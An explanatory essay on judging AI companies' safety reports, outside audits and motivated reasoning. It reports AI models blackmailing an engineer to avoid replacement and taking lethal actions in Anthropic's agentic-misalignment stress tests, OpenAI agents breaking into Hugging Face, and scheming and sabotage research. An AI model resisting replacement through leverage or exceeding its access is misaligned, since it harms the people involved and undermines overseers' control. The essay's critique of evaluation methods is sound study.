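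Anthropic also had better evidence than it published. It privately gave METR an analysis of how its staff used the model, results on a general capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful, though not enough without the outside evidence. When a hired advocate makes a weak case, it suggests that nothing better was available. Readers can infer less from a company's weak published argument, because the company may have a stronger one that it considers too sensitive or too troublesome to publish.

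It is more worrying when a company admits flaws in its argument but doesn't change its conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) made this complaint about Anthropic's next report, from August 2026. He found that the company several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Some concessions are too small to matter, but a reader who finds one should check whether the company lowered its confidence or explained why it didn't.

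### Ask what filters the outside reviewer

An outside reviewer also has a reporting rule, which depends partly on what the company lets the reviewer see and publish. METR (2025) received the unredacted text, a critical draft by an internal Anthropic team, and interviews with key employees for a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by its models. But it still had to take many of the company's claims on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the Opus 4.6 version, also drew on an unredacted copy and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

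METR reviewed the automated research section under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't veto or redact anything, and the published criticism is good evidence that it didn't insist on praise. Still, a veto could mean that the public sees only the reviews companies can tolerate. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have known to ask why if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redacting sensitive details.

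Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted terms closer to that in a broader pilot in early 2026. They let METR test internal models and examine private evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. According to METR, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because only someone who has seen a deleted passage can judge the deletion.

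These reviews have depended on companies agreeing to them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, had the power to order an outside review of the August 2026 report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't.

Outside auditing should soon become more common. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates implement an accord the companies signed in September. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the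 auditors to finish.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she gains if the rules favor accredited firms like hers. But anyone can check whether the accord contains the definitions she says are missing.

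The freedom to choose an auditor can weaken even an honest audit. In the invented outside test described earlier, a safe model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If a company can quietly try three independent auditors and publish only a favorable result, a dangerous model has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, and a safe model is almost certain to get one. A published pass then leaves the probability of danger at 5.1% instead of 2.4%, even though each auditor did the same work. The reader should therefore check whether the company named its auditor and the scope of the work before the audit began.

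Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and their joint letter says he took care to remove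 sensitive details before sharing material.

The public statements don't settle which account is right, and OpenAI hasn't given details of the alleged violations. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, future reviewers may hear less from OpenAI's staff, even if the dismissals were justified. Readers of the next outside review of an OpenAI model have reason to check whether the reviewers could speak to employees privately and what protection those employees had.

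### Why silence should cost more than a poor report

The companies still deserve credit for much of what outsiders know. METR learned about the five dissenting survey answers because Anthropic disclosed them in the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic also reported in the Claude 4 card that the model used blackmail in a test, and OpenAI volunteered that its models were close to its own danger threshold. These admissions resemble the alarming report in the last row of the table, and a reader should give them more weight than reassurance from the same source. The companies also know far more about their models than anyone else, because they have the training records and can watch their staff use the models every day. An outsider who ignored what they publish would often have very little information.

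A contributor to LessWrong predicted in 2026 that system cards will get worse. Companies may hand the writing to AI systems that are only just good enough, test earlier versions of a model than the one they release, and rely more on secret information that outsiders can't check. The contributor's main worry is that companies will have more incentive to mislead, because as the real danger rises, an honest report becomes more likely to provoke a government into slowing the company down. AI could also run more thorough experiments, and rivals and governments will have more reason to read closely, but the contributor expects these effects to be weaker. Reed and colleagues, however, had the impression in 2025 that reports had been getting more detailed.

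The proposed remedy is for outsiders to examine the cards much more closely, checking each argument and asking the designers of a test what they make of the results. It comes with a warning that companies shouldn't face more hostility for publishing a poor card than for publishing none. Otherwise criticism falls mainly on the companies that disclose the most, and the rest are safest saying nothing. Economists' disclosure models predict openness only because buyers in them treat silence as the worst sign. The contributor therefore suggests that a critic who finds an admitted mistake in one company's card should also name the rivals that haven't said whether they made the same mistake, and call on them to answer.

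## Writing advocacy and research when you already have a conclusion

Critics, campaigners and researchers usually have a conclusion in mind before they start writing. In *A Rational Argument*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that Mortimer Q. Snodgrass's new campaign manager wants to build an impeccably rational argument that Snodgrass is the best candidate for mayor. Yudkowsky says this can't be done, even if every fact in the argument is true and relevant.

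In his example, the local newspaper sent all the candidates 16 questions, but a meteorite destroyed its offices before it could print the answers. Snodgrass compares well with his opponents on every question except Question 11, which asks whether he is or has ever been a supervillain. If the manager prints the questionnaire without Question 11, voters have to guess what is missing. But Yudkowsky thinks the manager went wrong earlier, by checking whether the answers favored Snodgrass before deciding whether to print them. A manager who would have thrown away an unfavorable questionnaire is filtering the evidence even when printing a favorable one in full.

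Yudkowsky allows only one honest way to write a campaign leaflet. Before being hired, the future campaign manager gathers evidence on all the candidates, writes a checklist for choosing between them, and works through it. The manager then offers to run the campaign of the candidate it favors, say Snodgrass, and prints the checklist as the leaflet. If Snodgrass had been a worse candidate, the same checklist would have led to someone else, but reasons collected after the hiring would still have favored him. A manager who later learns something damaging about Snodgrass can't honestly keep printing the checklist as their reason for supporting him.

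A commenter, James Bach, objected that rejecting a sound argument because its author went looking for it is a kind of ad hominem, and that mathematicians often prove theorems by working backward. Yudkowsky told another reader to count valid evidence no matter who cites it, but to add it up themselves. A later commenter explained that theorems are different because anyone can check each step of a proof, so it doesn't matter what the author left out, but omitted evidence can change the answer in an argument about probabilities.

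Schwitzgebel and Ellis think it is often permissible to look for reasons after reaching a view, so long as no distorting factor, such as a salary, guides the search. A hired campaign manager can still publish true facts about Snodgrass and say who is paying, but can't honestly present those facts as the reasoning that would lead an impartial voter to choose Snodgrass.

### Why good intentions are not enough

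The campaign manager knows who is paying, but many writers have no such reminder of their bias. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), Seth Herd, who studied the brain mechanisms behind biases before moving to AI safety, describes motivated reasoning as mostly unconscious. An argument that might prove us wrong feels unpleasant, and our attention moves elsewhere before we have properly considered it. This can happen even when we sincerely intend to be fair.

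Herd cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues of experiments in which people chose what to read, usually from a list of titles. People chose material that agreed with them nearly twice as often as material that disagreed (an odds ratio of 1.92, or about 66% of choices).

Expertise doesn't usually reduce the bias, since knowledge and intelligence help people justify their conclusions as well as correct them. Herd reports that findings suggesting expertise makes the bias worse haven't replicated.

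Telling people to be objective doesn't solve the problem. Taber and Lodge (2006) asked participants to set their feelings aside while judging political arguments. Those with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge still spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with and used most of the extra time to attack them. Herd regards this as close to the worst case.

People can be much better at testing a claim when they dislike it. In a standard puzzle, participants are given a rule about a set of cards and have to turn over the ones that could disprove it. Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave some participants a rule implying they might die early. About 50% of them chose the right cards, compared with about 15% of the others. A writer can use this by asking what they would check if an opponent had made the same claim.

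Herd also estimates how much these biases distort a belief when they combine, though this estimate is much less certain than the experiments. He multiplies eight factors. Four are the effects of bias on how a person chooses a framing and selects, evaluates and remembers evidence, and the other four are the same effects for the influence of people they trust. After adjusting for biases that pull in different directions, he estimates that someone who should be 50% confident ends up at 58% if they are very careful, 69% if they are careful mainly about selecting evidence, and 86% if they are a typical thinker.

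Herd calls his figures for framing a wild guess, and no study has measured the total. He also assumes that choosing 1.9 times as much material that agrees with a belief multiplies the odds of that belief by 1.9. That doesn't follow, because ten articles on one side may all repeat the same evidence. His estimate is best read as an illustration of how small biases in the same direction can add up.

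### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

Checking unwelcome evidence more strictly can also be rational. Herd cites a formal proof by Little (2025) about studies that don't measure people's beliefs and have only a rough indicator of their motives, such as party membership. It shows that for anyone who seems biased in such a study, an unbiased person with different priors would have reached the same conclusions.

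Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in a claim and thinks one study in five is flawed. A sound study always gives the right answer, and a flawed one is equally likely to give either answer. If a new study supports the claim, the chance that it is flawed is 12%. If it contradicts the claim, the chance is 56%, so the researcher has good reason to spend more time looking for errors in it. But unless they find one, their confidence should fall from 90% to 50%. Their prior doesn't justify staying at 90% after they have checked the unwelcome study harder and found nothing wrong.

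Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured people's prior beliefs and found that their preferences had a separate effect on how they judged a study. People rated the study's methods much lower when they disliked its results than when they hadn't seen the results. A reviewer can avoid some of this bias by judging the methods before reading the results.

### The case against trusting Anthropic

In November 2025, a critic published a long post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy. The critic said they hoped employees would put more pressure on the company or consider leaving work that makes its models more capable. The critic lists promises that Anthropic allegedly broke or weakened, its lobbying against safety laws, and secret agreements that stopped some former employees from criticizing it. For example, the critic reports that Anthropic removed a written commitment to plan for a pause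 in scaling up its models and did not announce the change. The critic also concedes that other leading AI companies are worse.

The critic asks employees how likely they would be to see all this if the leadership cared more about winning the race than about safety, and how likely if Anthropic were being truthful with them. Together, the two questions express a likelihood ratio in ordinary language. The critic explained in the comments that they wanted employees to answer seriously, "without writing the bottom line first".

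However, the critic chose what went on the list, and any company that makes thousands of decisions will make some that look bad. Readers therefore need to ask how likely it is that a determined critic could compile an equally damaging list about a trustworthy company. Some items count for much more than others by this test. A trustworthy company might well change its mind about a bill, but it would rarely drop a safety commitment without telling anyone.

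One commenter, who disclosed that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares, thought the critic wrote the post more to lower trust in Anthropic than to understand it. The commenter also found it hard to tell the critic's evidence from inference. For instance, the critic says that Anthropic is basically as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. The critic might know how each company divides its staff and computing power, or might know only that both sell products.

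The critic asked for specific errors and argued that a blunt verdict can be accurate. An Anthropic employee said he had a lot of non-public information pointing the other way, which readers couldn't check. The critic made corrections, and removed a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee after learning it was someone else's recollection of a conversation. But asking for errors doesn't fully answer the complaint about selection.

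### One-sided advocacy and candor

One-sided advocacy is reasonable when the opponent can answer fully and the audience hears the answer. A defender could say that a critic with limited space and impatient readers need not present Anthropic's side, because Anthropic has plenty of staff and money to do so itself. This defense is weaker when the opponent's best evidence is confidential, as the Anthropic employee said his was.

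One-sided material can also mislead the advocate's own allies. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025), the LessWrong writer Raemon asks how people worried about AI could build a lasting political bloc and still think clearly. He is especially concerned about mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. The pressure to keep quiet spreads from politicians to the people raising money for them, who become reluctant to question the story they are telling, so donors end up relying on information that their own side has filtered.

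Raemon once donated to the candidate Carrick Flynn, largely because Flynn belonged to the effective altruism movement, and felt uneasy about it. He later gave $7,000 to Alex Bores more confidently because Bores had got an AI safety bill passed. A record of acting on AI safety is harder to fake than a claim to care about it.

Raemon proposes that some people evaluate candidates while others rally support, since few people are good at both. The evaluators would work as individuals so they don't have to protect an organization's reputation. They would separate what they observed from what they inferred, and publish their assessments after the fundraising ends. When a commenter asked who would watch the evaluators, Raemon answered that readers could spot-check the published work. Spot-checks are useful for the next campaign, but because the assessments are published after the fundraising, they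 come too late for donors who have already given.

Some advocates slightly misrepresent their views to try to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* argues that nobody can reliably forecast how a statement will move that range once allies, journalists and opponents react. An advocate who exaggerates therefore risks losing trust for a benefit they can't predict.

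A lawyer can reasonably argue one side, because everyone in court knows the lawyer's role and the other side gets to reply. Someone who expects to campaign about AI for years is better off being candid, because their allies will repeat what they write, often to people who never hear the other side. If the writer leaves out Question 11, those allies will be unprepared when an opponent brings it up.

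### The blackmail experiment

Researchers can also have a message in mind before they have a result. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment in which AI models blackmailed people at a fictional company. It developed from a test in the Claude 4 system card, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described in a post about the experiment. In that test, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

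Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. The models had access to sensitive information and faced a threat of replacement, a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans, or both. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario with both kinds of pressure, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death, as Fortune (2025) reported.

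Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes its scenarios as artificial stress tests and states that the company knew of no such behavior in real use at the time. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the models few options besides failing at their goal or doing harm. Putting the important facts so close together may also have made blackmail an unusually obvious choice.

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By this account, the team wanted results visceral enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never thought about it.

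This makes it important to know how many scenarios the researchers tried and what they would have done with a dull result. It doesn't mean that they had fixed the result, since the models could have refused to blackmail anyone, leaving nothing vivid to describe.

One clear case is enough to show that blackmail can occur, no matter how many scenarios it took to find. The experiment therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion that current safety training didn't reliably prevent such behavior.

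The number of scenarios tried matters much more for judging how prone a model is to blackmail. Suppose a bad model would resort to blackmail in 20% of the scenarios a team might write, and a better model in 2%. If the team writes one scenario and gets blackmail, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of the bad model. If it writes 100 and publishes only one that produced blackmail, it would almost certainly find one with the bad model, but it would also have an 87% chance of finding one with the better model, so the ratio is only about 1.15. If the team reports how many of the 100 produced blackmail, readers can easily tell a model with about 20 from a model with about two.

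Even that count wouldn't show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the team wrote the scenarios to provoke blackmail. The 96% rate is for one scenario. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers would need a representative sample of what models do when people give them real work.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* (2025), published the same day as Anthropic's experiment, defended artificial tests of this kind. These tests are useful for finding a failure before it hurts anyone. A crash test is contrived too, and engineers learn a lot from it without treating it as an estimate of how often drivers hit walls.

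### What ape-language research got wrong

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers recorded impressive moments like this without working out how often they would occur by chance. Many researchers were devoted to their animals and hoped for a historic discovery, which the paper calls perfect conditions for "extreme forms of motivated reasoning".

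The psychologist Herb Terrace had the same hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim. But he recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated request for an orange. Terrace published the negative result, and funding for the field collapsed. He began with a hypothesis he favored, as many scientists do, but he kept records that could prove him wrong.

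Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that attributes human-like thoughts to models without justification. They distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then observed it acting unethically to do so. To learn about its propensity, they would need to compare it with a model that hadn't received that instruction.

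The paper reviews the blackmail test among other evidence, but Anthropic's full experiment reported rates for many models, so it was more than an anecdote. The criticism applies better to the choice of scenario and to phrases such as "deliberate strategic reasoning", which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces from Anthropic's report.

The comparison with apes is also limited, because little harm would have followed if scientists had taken ten more years to recognize a chimpanzee's grammar, but overlooking a real tendency to blackmail in an AI model could do serious harm. Anthropic gave early warning as a reason for its tests. Summerfield and colleagues, who want more rigorous methods because they take the risks seriously, accept that releasing preliminary findings can be useful. The risk of missing a dangerous tendency is a good reason to publish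 early, but it doesn't justify claiming more than the test measured.

### Text drafted by an AI model

A writer can now get a page of arguments for almost any conclusion from an AI model in seconds. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), TsviBT argues that people shouldn't share text from a large language model (LLM) as if they had written it themselves. The post links to "Rationalization" and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the probability in the coin example "could be almost anything". Identical texts can deserve different responses if different processes produced them.

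TsviBT's main concern is that an assertion should come from someone who stakes their reputation on it. Readers can ask that person what they meant, what other explanations they considered and what would change their mind, and can remember whether they turned out to be right. Someone who posts a model's arguments without thinking them through can't answer such questions honestly. Some of the post's complaints about the quality of AI writing may soon be outdated, but this concern applies however good the writing is.

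A commenter replied that the author's state of mind matters very little for many texts. If a model writes a proof that a computer can check, the reader needs only the proof. This exception is fair, and much like the one for theorems in the debate over the campaign manager. But it doesn't cover an essay about whether to trust a company, because readers depend on the author to have looked for evidence on both sides.

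TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens the more a writer edits the text. But polishing the sentences isn't enough if the reasons still aren't the writer's own. Someone who came to distrust a company over one broken promise, and then publishes nine more reasons suggested by a model, misleads readers about what persuaded them. They should check the nine reasons, say that they found them afterward, and mention any reasons they found that pointed the other way. Publishing the prompt also helps, because a prompt like "Give me the ten best arguments against this company" shows readers how the writer filtered the evidence.

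### Checking a draft

Before publishing, a writer who already has a conclusion can go through the following steps. The first has to come before the research.

- Write down what result would change your mind, and roughly how far. If nothing would, call the work advocacy. In a test for blackmail, you might decide that fewer than two cases in 100 scenarios would make you less worried.
- Count every scenario you tried, including early versions that you dropped or rewrote. "Three of our 40 scenarios produced blackmail" tells readers much more than a detailed account of one of the three.
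- Give the rule by which you chose the transcripts you quote. Five picked at random from all the runs show what the model usually did, while the five most alarming show the worst it did.
- Report the failures and the controls alongside the successes. For the blackmail test, one control would keep the emails about the affair but remove both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals.
- Declare your stake, including your employer, your investments and the effect you hope to have. If you designed an experiment partly to persuade policymakers, say so in the paper.
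- Ask someone who disagrees with you which fact they would most like you to include. If it is true and relevant, put it in, even if it is your candidate's answer to Question 11.
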